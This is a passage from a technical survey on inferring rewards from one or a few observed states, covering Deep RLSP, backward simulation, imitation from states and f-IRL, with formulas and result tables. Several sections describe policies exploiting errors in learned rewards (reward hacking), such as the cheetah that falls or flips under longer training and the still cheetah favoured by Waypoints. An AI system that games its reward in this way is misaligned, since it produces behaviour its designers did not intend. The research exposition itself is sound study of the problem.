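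In the apple world with $T = 3$ and two apples in the basket at the end, a backward run might have 0, 1, 1 and 2 apples in its four states, for a total of 4. Under the current weights Alice is indifferent to apples, and forward runs from the same empty basket average a total of 1. The difference is 3, so the learner raises the weight on apples. If it raises the weight so far that the forward runs average 6, the difference becomes −2 and the learner lowers the weight.

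The backward and forward runs can differ even though one pair of models is the inverse of the other, because the backward runs have to end in $s_0$ and the forward runs don't. Suppose the vase is intact in $s_0$ and the current hypothesis is that Alice likes breaking vases. The backward runs then contain an intact vase, while the forward runs from the same starting points break it. The two would match on average only if the learner drew $s_0$ from the states that the current policy tends to produce, so the gradient in effect measures how untypical the observed state is of someone with the current weights.

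The formula leaves out the term that corrects the exact gradient for good and bad luck. Lindner and colleagues drop this term because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero, but its average may not be zero over pasts selected for ending in $s_0$. Suppose Alice's only route runs past a wobbly vase that falls half the time no matter who walks by, and the vase is still standing. The exact gradient is zero, because she had no choice. Without the correction it is 0 − 0.5, so the learner wrongly infers that she was careful, when she was only lucky. It repeats this mistake at every update, because changing the weights cannot change the 0.5. The missing term is zero when the dynamics are deterministic, so leaving it out probably did little harm in MuJoCo, but it could do more in a house.

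### The training loop

Deep RLSP needs a simulator that it can start in any state and a set of recorded transitions, which can come from a robot acting at random. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the recorded data to turn each state into a list of features.
2. Train the inverse dynamics model on the same kind of data.
3. Set $T = 1$.
4. Train a policy for the current weights with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises return plus an entropy bonus and so approximates a Boltzmann-rational Alice.
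5. Train the inverse policy on transitions from this policy.
6. Simulate 200 runs backwards and forwards, take the difference in feature counts and adjust $\theta$.
7. Increase $T$ by one if the gradient has become small, or after ten updates in any case. Return to step 4, and stop at $T = 10$.

If the learner has several observed states, it averages their gradients.

The inverse policy is trained by supervised learning. The current policy picks an action in a stored state, the simulator provides the next state, and the network learns to predict the action from that next state. Because several different actions may lead to the same state, the network outputs a mixture of five Gaussians instead of a single action. The inverse dynamics model does output a single prediction, and Lindner and colleagues found that it worked better when predicting the change from the current state than when predicting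 the previous state directly.

The simulated runs are also added to the training data. If the inverse dynamics model guesses a previous state slightly wrong, the step from that state to the next may be physically impossible, and later models would learn from it. Before storing a step, Deep RLSP therefore puts the simulator in the guessed state, executes the action and records where the robot ends up. This relabelling keeps the training data consistent with physics, but it doesn't correct the backward runs used to compute the gradient.

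Lindner and colleagues found that increasing $T$ gradually was crucial for performance. One-step runs are much easier to make agree than ten-step runs, which vary more and accumulate more model error. The weights are already roughly right by the time the horizon is long.

Random data was not enough for every robot. In the inverted pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and under random actions the pole falls almost immediately. The random data therefore had no examples of a balanced pole for training the inverse dynamics model, so Lindner and colleagues added runs from an expert policy that balances it. This gave the learner information about expert behavior beyond the few states it received as evidence.

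### Why one state cannot also teach the features

Without a hand-written list of features, an obvious idea is to let a neural network compute the reward straight from the state and train it with the same gradient. Lindner and colleagues reject this because one state contains too little information to decide which features matter. The network could simply learn

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

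If this reward is scaled up enough, a Boltzmann-rational Alice will go to $s_0$ whenever she can get there, so the reward explains the observation extremely well. It is useless for anything else, because a robot that followed it would treat smashing a vase as no worse than moving a slipper by an inch.

Deep RLSP avoids this by learning the features from the recorded transitions and only the weights from $s_0$. The features come from a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each state as a list of numbers from which a second network can reconstruct it. Lindner and colleagues used 30 features, more than the cheetah's raw state contains, so the network recoded the state rather than summarising it. The training does not connect the features to what a person would care about. It seems to have been adequate for robots that run, where speed and posture are most of the state, but a vase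 might be a very small part of a reconstructed room.

For the same reason, Lindner and colleagues did not expect learned features to work in the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, where a door is just one location among many. They kept the hand-written features there, and Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever the exact algorithm had. They compared it with a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling $s_0$:

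$$\theta = \frac{\phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}.$$

In the battery world, AverageFeatures rewarded keeping the last spare battery, whereas Deep RLSP inferred that Alice had used one to keep the train running. AverageFeatures picked apples but avoided the furthest tree, because it also rewarded the robot for staying where it started. Its failure to protect the vase is weaker evidence against it, because the feature counts broken vases and so was zero in $s_0$ and received a weight of zero. Counting unbroken vases would probably have fixed this.

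### What is lost without the starting state

The inverse models should depend on where Alice started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing her walk out of San Francisco airport. If she began the day in New York, she took a different flight than if she began it in Tokyo, so the right inverse policy differs. Learning this dependence would require training both inverse models only on runs of length $T$ from plausible starting states.

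Deep RLSP instead trains the models on a mixture of runs, which gives up the information about the start. But the models can then learn from the kinds of states that occur in backward simulation, and the algorithm works even when Alice's starting state is unknown. The value of $T$ also matters less because it no longer represents a known gap between the start and the observation, so the algorithm can begin with $T = 1$ and increase it.

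The learner may get stuck on a past in which nothing happened. If the backward runs stay in $s_0$ and the current policy does nothing, the feature counts match, the gradient is zero and learning stops. For example, two apples in a basket are evidence that Alice wants apples only if the basket once held fewer.

Lindner and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments, but they still tested a partial remedy that gives a backward run more weight the more its earliest state resembles a sample from the known starting distribution. The remedy left the gridworld results unchanged and the MuJoCo results broadly similar. The MuJoCo robots have no obvious equivalent of the empty basket, so the tests provide little evidence about cases in which the starting state is essential.

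### Ten steps back, but not thirty

Each backward step takes the previous prediction as its input, so errors build up. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a standard bound for forward models. If the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$, then the error after $k$ steps is at most

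$$\epsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i.$$

The same argument applies to a deterministic model run in reverse, but $L$ may be very different. If a robot loses 10% of its speed to friction at each step, then $L = 0.9$ going forwards, because friction shrinks errors along with the speed. The bound is 6.5$\epsilon$ after ten steps and 9.6$\epsilon$ after thirty. Going backwards, $L = 1/0.9$, and the bound is about 17$\epsilon$ after ten steps and 203$\epsilon$ after thirty. Systems that settle down over time are therefore harder to simulate backwards than forwards.

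Lindner and colleagues tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results than with 10. Compounding error is the likely cause, because the backward runs looked reasonable for up to ten steps but had much larger errors beyond that. For the cheetah, ten steps is half a second. Lindner and colleagues suspect that this short horizon explains why a cheetah trained from one balancing state sometimes fell over.

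They also tried replacing the simulator with a model of the forward dynamics learned from the initial data. The resulting reward and policy worked inside the learned model but not in the real environment. A recurrent state-space model, which learns a compact state and its dynamics together, failed in the same way and was too brittle to train reliably. Updating the features and the inverse dynamics model during training did not help and sometimes made the results significantly worse, probably because the features used by the other networks kept changing and those networks lost what they had learned.

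Deep RLSP can also learn a reward that is good enough to guide a lightly trained policy but whose optimal behaviour is not the intended skill. Lindner and colleagues used it to copy two cheetah skills, balancing and jumping. The policies trained briefly alongside the reward imitated the skills fairly well. When the researchers optimised a new policy thoroughly for the finished reward, however, the balancing cheetah tended to fall or flip forwards and the jumping one moved erratically. Longer policy training within the loop seemed to narrow the gap, but the researchers were unable to test this fully.

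In a later article, Lindner and colleagues wrote that their simple methods for learning the features and models were unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots. They hoped that progress in model-based reinforcement learning would solve the problem.

### Backward models since 2021

Deep RLSP appears to have no direct successor. The closest later work is by Chandra and colleagues, who infer a person's goal from one snapshot. They also trace paths backwards, using a method from computer graphics that traces light from a camera back to its source. At each step, their sampler picks a likely previous state and multiplies the path's weight by the probability that the person would have made that move, divided by the probability with which the sampler picked it. Because of this weighting, a poor pick adds noise but does not bias the result. Deep RLSP has no such correction, so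 errors in its inverse models directly affect the gradient.

Unlike Deep RLSP, the method of Chandra and colleagues also weights each path by how plausible its starting state is, and it ends paths at random, with a compensating weight, instead of fixing $T$. On simple grids, its estimates from ten samples per goal came close to its estimates from a thousand samples, though they were less close on a puzzle with letter blocks. The method needs the forward transition probabilities and a list of candidate goals to score one by one. It is therefore suited to inferring which of three gems someone is walking towards, but not to searching over 30 continuous weights.

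Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have built better backward models for other purposes. *BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to generate a whole sequence of past states that ends in a given state. The model generates the states together, so it doesn't feed each predicted state into the next prediction. The paper uses these sequences as extra training data for reinforcement learning, and the model takes as input how much reward the past should contain. In reward inference that amount is unknown, and the model would have to adapt every time $\theta$ changed.

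*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) builds a forward model that is exactly reversible. On videos of simple physical systems such as pendulums, the model run backwards recovers earlier frames about as well as it predicts later ones. But it needs the recorded actions, which a learner given only one state does not have. Reversibility also means that each state and action has exactly one predecessor, whereas in a house many different pasts can end in the same broken vase.

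Forward models have also improved, which matters because Deep RLSP failed without a simulator. *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that a model of quadrotor flight accumulates much less error when it predicts in a learned representation than when it predicts the physical state directly. Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model predicts the physical state directly. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates compounding error.

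A good forward model might make a backward one unnecessary. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a robot that tracks several objects but observes them only occasionally. When an observation disagrees with its prediction, the robot adjusts an earlier state and reruns the forward model, so the corrected history is always one the model could have produced. A reward learner could search for Alice's past in the same way, but it would have to search over her actions as well as the earlier state, and weight each history by how likely she was to act that way.

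## How the sampled states are generated, and what one, ten or fifty of them yield

To test Deep RLSP on states from a demonstrator whose reward they knew, Lindner and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train a policy on the true reward for each MuJoCo task. They drew 1, 10 or 50 states at random from that policy's runs and gave Deep RLSP only these states as evidence. They then trained a new policy at length on the reward Deep RLSP inferred and measured the new policy's return under the true reward.

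A state sampled this way can come from any moment of a cheetah's run, whereas the room that Alice's robot finds on its first day is the last state she left. The demonstrator is also unusually easy to model, because Deep RLSP models it with soft actor-critic, the same algorithm that produced it. The experiments therefore test whether a few states are informative enough when the behavioural model is roughly right, but not whether that model suits people.

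A separate, random policy generated the data for the rest of the system. Lindner and colleagues used 100 random runs to train the features and 1,000 to train the inverse dynamics model. For the pendulum they added the expert runs mentioned earlier, so even the pendulum's "one state" results draw on other expert behaviour.

### Returns on four tasks

The table below compares Deep RLSP with three other methods. With several states, AverageFeatures rewards the robot for resembling their average. Waypoints rewards it for resembling whichever sampled state it currently matches best:

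$$r(s) = \max_i \frac{\phi(s_0^i)}{\lVert \phi(s_0^i) \rVert} \cdot \phi(s).$$

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a network to tell the policy's transitions from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy when the network mistakes its transitions for the demonstrator's. GAIL received a full transition, including the action and the next state, for every state that the other methods received. Each entry is the average return over three runs, with the standard error in brackets. With one state, Waypoints is the same as AverageFeatures.

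| Task and return of the source policy | States | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, 1,000 | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | – | 1,000 (0) |
| | 10 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 3.7 (0.3) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah forward, 13,236 | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | – | −288 (55) |
| | 10 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
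| | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −126 (38) | −54 (295) |
| Cheetah backward, 13,361 | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | – | −335 (46) |
| | 10 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | −509 (87) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run, 3,274 | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | – | 991 (9) |
| | 10 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
| | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 14 (4) | 501 (227) |
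| Hopper, a fall costs reward, 3,363 | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | – | 990 (9) |
| | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |
| | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 1,612 (785) | 508 (259) |

Using more states did not consistently improve the results. When the cheetah ran forward, Deep RLSP reached 35% of the source policy's return with one state, 52% with ten and 46% with fifty. The drop from ten to fifty is only about 1.2 standard errors of the difference, so it is weak evidence that the extra states lowered the return. The variant that favours backward runs with a plausible starting state showed the opposite order, reaching 6,299 with ten states and 7,657 with fifty. Three runs per entry are too few to tell whether ten or fifty states work better.

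The cheetah results seem steadier with ten states than with one. The standard error fell from 2,073 to 421 for running forward and from 2,733 to 249 for running backward, and it also fell sharply for the variant. One possible reason is that a single sampled state can be uninformative, while ten rarely all are. But AverageFeatures stayed erratic at running forward however many states it had, so the choice of states can't be the only source of variation.

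No individual pendulum run scored close to the averages. The return is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. Because returns can't be negative, the standard error of three runs can only be this close to their average if one run earned nearly all of the total. So with 1, 10 or 50 states, in each case one of the three runs learned to balance the pole and the other two dropped it almost at once.

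In the hopper task, the scoring rule affected the results more than the number of states did. Deep RLSP's policies hop as intended but tend to fall forward, which ends the run. GAIL's policies stand still or topple slowly, so they collect reward for longer. When Lindner and colleagues let the run continue after a fall and applied a penalty instead, Deep RLSP's score with ten states rose from 47 to 2,998, while GAIL's scores hardly changed.

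We can't infer much about small samples from GAIL's failure on the half-cheetah, because GAIL also failed there with a full trajectory. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran GAIL from the same software library with a trajectory of 1,000 steps, including actions. It scored −0.33 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

### Why averaging won at running

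AverageFeatures has no information about dynamics beyond what its features contain, yet with one state it reached 93% of the source policy's return for running backward. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a single state specifies running very well. The state includes the cheetah's speed, and the reward is a product of feature values, so a cheetah that moves faster in the observed direction gets more reward, which is close to how the true reward works.

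Balancing a pole is a different kind of goal, because the pole should lean neither left nor right. AverageFeatures kept the pole up for only three to six steps, possibly because a reward that keeps rising in one direction has no peak in the middle. This explanation is rough, since the learned features are not simply angles and speeds.

Waypoints uses the same features and failed at running, and a small example suggests why. Suppose two sampled states of a running cheetah have a speed of 3, one with a leg angle of 1 and the other with −1. Their average is a speed of 3 and an angle of 0, so AverageFeatures rewards speed and ignores the leg. Waypoints takes the better match of the two, which gives

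$$r = \frac{3 \times \text{speed} + |\text{angle}|}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

A cheetah that lies still with its leg at an angle of 10 now gets as much reward as one running at a speed of 3 with its leg at an angle of 1. Taking the maximum lets the robot exploit details that vary from state to state, which averaging cancels.

In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) develop the idea of averaging further. They first train a model on unlabelled behaviour. The model learns features that encode which states a policy will go on to visit, and a family of policies, one for each direction in the feature space. To imitate an expert, they average the features over the states of one demonstration and pick the matching policy, which takes less than five seconds. Averaged over their tasks, this earned about 69% of the expert's return, compared with 31% for copying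 the expert's actions directly. The same method earned only about 13% when built on DIAYN, which discovers skills without a reward, so the success of averaging depends heavily on the pretrained model. The average discards the order of the states, but Pirotta and colleagues note that this did no harm in their tasks because each state includes speeds.

### Balancing from one state, jumping from fifty

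Lindner and colleagues also wanted to copy behaviour that no written reward describes. To get demonstrators, they used DADS, an unsupervised method that trains a policy to perform many distinct skills with predictable effects. They ran it on the half-cheetah and discarded all forms of running. The two skills left were jumping forward in big leaps and moving slowly forward while balanced on the front leg.

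There was no true reward to score the copies against, so the researchers judged them by watching videos. They also trained a small network to tell five-step pieces of each copy from pieces of the original, expecting good copies to be harder to tell apart. The methods got similar scores on this test, even though the AverageFeatures and Waypoints policies looked nothing like the skills, so the researchers gave the scores little weight.

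Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state, and ten or fifty states gave similar results. Jumping needed more states. With one, the cheetah hopped erratically, with ten it made slightly bigger jumps, and with fifty it matched the original jumping fairly closely. GAIL did worse at balancing when it had more data. From one transition it produced a cheetah propped on its front leg and head, but from ten or fifty it produced nothing like balancing.

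Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single state reveals more about balancing than about jumping. A photograph of a cheetah on its front leg could show a balance or the middle of a flip, but a sampled state also includes joint velocities, and when these are low, a flip is very unlikely. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be performing many different jumps.

The likelihood ratios from the vase example apply here too. Suppose a balancing cheetah spends 90% of its time near the observed state, and a cheetah with any other goal spends 5%. One such state favours balancing by 18 to 1. Now suppose a cheetah that makes big leaps is in the air 60% of the time, and one that makes small hops 40%. One airborne state favours big leaps by only 1.5 to 1, and it takes seven independent airborne states to reach 17 to 1. Seven consecutive frames of one jump would be much weaker evidence, because each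 frame largely determines the next.

### Light and heavy training on the same reward

The skill videos show policies that Deep RLSP trained while it was still adjusting the reward. For the table of returns, the researchers trained policies on the finished reward for much longer. The same long training made both skills worse, as the previous section described.

Inside the loop, the cheetah's policy trains for 10,000 steps after each change to the reward. In the final evaluation, it trains for 2 million steps on one fixed reward, 200 times as many. The loop carries the policy over from one update to the next and can make up to 100 updates, so the total inside the loop can approach a million steps. But the reward keeps changing during those steps, which gives the policy little time to find and exploit the errors in any one version. Lindner and colleagues would have preferred to judge the policies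 from the loop on every task, because policies can often exploit errors in a learned reward, but they could not train those policies for long enough.

Running is probably a forgiving test in this respect. If a reward increases mainly with speed, more training produces a faster cheetah, which also scores higher on the true reward. Balancing has no similar quantity that a policy can keep increasing to improve its true reward.

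*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar problem in a different setting. It tests a method that uses human feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible at traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps. A reward that needs this precaution does not meet even the weakest standard of reward recovery, which is that it produces the same behaviour.

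### From fifty states to whole trajectories

Even the smallest samples in most experiments from 2025 and 2026 contain more evidence than Lindner and colleagues ever used. The smallest is usually one trajectory, which in MuJoCo can contain 1,000 states. Yang and colleagues give their learner an expert's states without the actions, and reward the policy for making similar transitions. They measure similarity with learned features that place two states close together when one is easy to reach from the other. The policy also trains in the environment for a million steps. The table gives scores averaged over four simulated robots, where an expert again scores 100.

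| Expert data | Data used to learn the features | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | 10,000 random transitions | 99.1 |
| One trajectory, every tenth transition | 10,000 random transitions | 96.3 |
| Five trajectories | 10,000 random transitions | 98.7 |
| Ten trajectories | 10,000 random transitions | 99.1 |
| A million transitions | 10,000 random transitions | 99.7 |
| One trajectory | 1 million random transitions | 95.8 |
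| One trajectory | A partly trained policy | 96.3 |
| One trajectory | An expert policy | 97.2 |
| One trajectory | No learned features | 74.4 |

Using a thousand times as much expert data raised the score by 0.6 points. Keeping only every tenth transition, or about a hundred in all, lowered the score by 2.8 points, but this is within the range of changes caused by varying the amount of random data. A running robot repeats the same stride, so a hundred transitions probably show every part of it many times.

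The lower rows concern the sampling policy for the features. It made little difference whether this policy was random, partly trained or expert, but removing the learned features lowered performance by 25 points. Random data were inadequate for the pendulum in Lindner and colleagues, but there the same data also had to train the inverse dynamics model. In Yang and colleagues, the policy's own practice covers the states that the random data miss.

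In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026), the learner cannot practise and has only a fixed log of mediocre behaviour. It rewards each 32-step stretch of the log for its similarity to stretches of the expert's states. Going from one expert episode to ten changed the score from 67.9 to 68.2 on the hopper and from 84.6 to 83.7 on the two-legged walker. The log may limit the scores here, because more expert episodes cannot add actions that the log lacks.

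Qu and colleagues also cut expert episodes into 32-step clips and discarded the order of the clips. With a quarter as many expert states as in one full episode, the hopper scored 67.1 and the half-cheetah 45.2, compared with 67.9 and 48.0 for the intact episode. The order of events across a whole episode therefore mattered little in these tasks, but performance fell substantially when the method compared single states instead of short runs of neighbouring states.

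In other experiments, having just one trajectory lowers performance more. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ten trajectories with one over five runs. With one, the average return fell from 3,540 to 3,238 on the half-cheetah, from 886 to 749 on the hopper and from 1,526 to 1,152 on the walker. The standard deviation between runs on the half-cheetah also rose from 44 to 340, similar to the unsteadiness of Deep RLSP with one state. With three trajectories, the half-cheetah and the hopper did about as well as with ten. *IL-SOAR* (2025) reports comparable performance overall with 1 and 16 trajectories. It found notable differences only on the ant and the humanoid, two robots with many joints, when the learner saw only states.

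Success rates on robot-arm tasks show the same levelling off, sometimes well below 100%. In *Generalize and Guide* (2026), a learner that already had demonstrations of other tasks pressed a button behind a wall 80% of the time after five demonstrations of that task. On block stacking, its success rate stopped rising at about 60%. The paper suggests that succeeding in the remaining 40% of cases probably requires a more sophisticated reward function or a better reinforcement learning algorithm. Block stacking did improve when the learner had demonstrations of four other tasks instead of two.

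### States from people, simulators and failed attempts

The MuJoCo demonstrators above are all trained policies, which are easy to sample but may be poor substitutes for people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare versions of GAIL and related methods. They used 11 trajectories per task and kept every twentieth state and action. These methods turn $D$, the estimated probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, into a reward. The reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ worked best with trained demonstrators, while $-\ln(1-D)$ worked best with human ones. When a person demonstrated how to open a door with a robotic hand, the learner did better if it used only the states.

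Orsini and colleagues conclude that a method chosen on artificial demonstrations may do badly on human ones. They had human data for only two tasks, door opening and hammering, but their warning applies especially to Deep RLSP, because the same algorithm produced both its demonstrator and its behavioural model.

*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares 864 synthetic robot-arm episodes with 864 human ones. The synthetic episodes were about as long and as varied as the human ones, but the synthetic demonstrator pushed an action to its limit in 16% of frames, compared with 3% for people, and its movements were 19% faster and much jerkier. Two demonstrators can therefore pass through similar positions at different speeds, so a learner that relies on velocities, as Deep RLSP did for balancing, might infer different rewards from them.

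Good demonstrations also leave out most of what can go wrong. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failed attempts at five robot-arm tasks. An operator guided the arm through mistakes by hand, a trained policy made its own mistakes, a person acted out failures on video, and a simulator generated failures from a script. Each attempt was labelled with how much of the task it completed, so it gives more information than unlabelled states. The researchers used the labelled attempts to adjust an existing reward model, then trained policies on the adjusted rewards.

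Across three of the tasks, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials with the original reward and in 60% to 73% with the adjusted ones. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average, but human video and simulation came close at much lower cost. Ten attempts per task by the trained policy were as useful as five guided by hand, but twenty made the reward model worse than no adjustment. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task but did harm at 25 to 30. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so they can't tell whether the extra attempts or the extra training caused the decline.

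One of their failures resembles the weakness of AverageFeatures. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start. The original reward model counted these as progress and gave the robot about half the full score before it had moved anything. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

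## Matching the whole distribution of visited states

With thousands of sampled states instead of fifty, a learner can estimate how often the demonstrator visits each part of the environment. It can then look for a reward whose optimal policy visits each part as often as the demonstrator does.

This is stricter than matching averages. Suppose Alice spends half of each evening at the left end of a long room and half at the right end, and the only feature is the distance from the left wall. A robot that stands in the middle all evening has the same feature counts as Alice but a completely different state distribution. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, compare the distributions themselves. They choose the reward parameters $\theta$ to minimise

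$$L(\theta) = \sum_s \rho_\theta(s)\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}\right),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's state distribution and $\rho_\theta$ is that of the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The function $f$ is convex with $f(1) = 0$, so the loss is zero when the distributions agree. Choosing $f(u) = u \ln u$ gives the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the learner misses states that the demonstrator visits. Choosing $f(u) = -\ln u$ gives the reverse divergence, which is large when the learner visits states that the demonstrator avoids.

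A state that the demonstrator visits often need not have a high reward. In one test, Ni and colleagues used no demonstrator and instead wrote down a target distribution that was uniform over a square room. The agent started in the bottom left corner. The recovered reward rose with distance from that corner, because the agent passes through the nearby states anyway and needs a higher reward to go to the far ones.

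### How the reward changes the visits

To improve the match, the learner has to know how a change in the reward changes the visits. *f-IRL* assumes that the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to

$$p(\tau)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(s_t)\Big),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of its transitions under the dynamics and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. This is the older maximum entropy model, which Gleave and Toyer show to be equivalent to the causal one when the dynamics are deterministic.

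Let $\eta_\tau(s)$ be the number of times that $\tau$ visits $s$, so that $\rho_\theta(s)$ is the average of $\eta_\tau(s)$ divided by $T$. Raising the reward of one state $s^*$ makes a trajectory more probable the more often it visits $s^*$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \rho_\theta(s)}{\partial r(s^*)} = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\, \mathrm{cov}_\tau\big(\eta_\tau(s),\, \eta_\tau(s^*)\big).$$

For example, raising the reward of the kitchen also increases visits to the hall if most routes to the kitchen go through it. Applying the chain rule to the loss gives the gradient:

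$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\, \mathrm{cov}_\tau\!\left(\sum_t h\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\right),\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right), \qquad h(u) = f(u) - f'(u)\,u.$$

For the forward divergence, $h(u) = -u$. Suppose each run visits one room. Alice chooses the kitchen 80% of the time and the study 20%, while the learner chooses each room half the time. The ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ is 1.6 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the study. If the reward is $\theta$ in the kitchen and zero in the study, and $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is −0.3, so the learner reduces the loss by raising $\theta$.

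The formula is little help when the learner visits very different states from the demonstrator. If the robot never enters a room that Alice uses, the ratio is zero everywhere the robot goes, and so is the covariance. To avoid this in their tests on running robots, Ni and colleagues computed the covariance over an equal mixture of the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories. This biases the gradient until the two sets of trajectories match. It also requires sums along whole demonstrator trajectories, so unlike the original formula, this version could not learn from unordered states.

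### A classifier in place of two densities

In a continuous environment the learner can't count visits to each state, but the gradient only needs the ratio of the two distributions. A classifier can estimate it. The learner trains a network $D$ on equal numbers of demonstrator states and its own states, to output the probability that a state came from the demonstrator. The best possible classifier is

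$$D^*(s) = \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s) + \rho_\theta(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)} = \frac{D^*(s)}{1 - D^*(s)}.$$

If a state makes up 3% of the demonstrator's data and 1% of the learner's, the output is 0.75 and the ratio is 3. With few demonstrator states, a flexible network may memorise them and output nearly 1 for each, which makes the estimated ratio far too large.

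GAIL's classifier usually takes state-action pairs as input, and its output serves directly as the reward. Training alternates between a few policy updates and a classifier update, which avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. However, once the policy's distribution matches the expert's, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. A constant reward can't train a new policy, so GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward.

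Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is designed to keep a reward by building it into the classifier's formula. Ni and colleagues argue that AIRL's gradient is biased and equals that of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning only once the policy matches the demonstrator's. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) introduces f-MAX, which extends GAIL to other divergences and can compare states without actions.

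Ni and colleagues compared these methods using state-only rewards and classifiers. The table gives the learner's return as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over three runs. Each cell lists the results for 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations.

| Robot | f-IRL, forward divergence | Maximum entropy | f-MAX, reverse divergence | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93, 0.90, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
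| Walker | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.47 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.94, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.41, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 |
| Ant | 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.71, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

One demonstration was nearly as good as sixteen on the first three robots. Matching the state distribution clearly outperformed the maximum entropy method only on the ant, and this advantage almost disappeared with sixteen demonstrations.

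New policies trained from scratch on the f-IRL rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return, so these rewards came close to the standard of producing the same behaviour as the expert. They did less well under new dynamics. When Ni and colleagues shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs, a policy trained on the f-IRL reward earned a return of 141, compared with 146 for the maximum entropy reward and 316 for the true reward.

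### Walking round a ring

Different behaviours can have identical state distributions. For example, Alice starts in a random room in a ring of twelve and moves one room clockwise at every step, so she spends a twelfth of her time in each. A robot that moves anticlockwise has the same distribution. So does a robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, or one that starts in a random room and stays there.

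A classifier that takes single states as input can only output 0.5 for every room. If f-IRL starts with the same reward everywhere, its policy moves at random, so the distributions already match and the gradient is zero. More data would not help. A different algorithm would not help either if the reward still depends on single states, because walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise earn the same expected return under every such reward.

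Using pairs of successive states solves the problem. Alice's walk produces the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (12, 1), while the anticlockwise walk produces (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on. The two walks have no pair in common, so a classifier can separate them perfectly, and a reward $r(s, s')$ can favour one direction.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) warn that matching the state distribution may fail in cyclic tasks, so they train GAIL's classifier on pairs of consecutive states instead. On simulated robots, their method did about as well as ordinary GAIL, which was also given the demonstrator's actions. Those actions can't always be inferred from the pairs, but Torabi and colleagues only want to reproduce the actions' effects.

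f-IRL can copy forward running from single states because MuJoCo states include velocities. A photograph does not, so Torabi and colleagues gave their classifier three consecutive frames when the demonstrations were videos.

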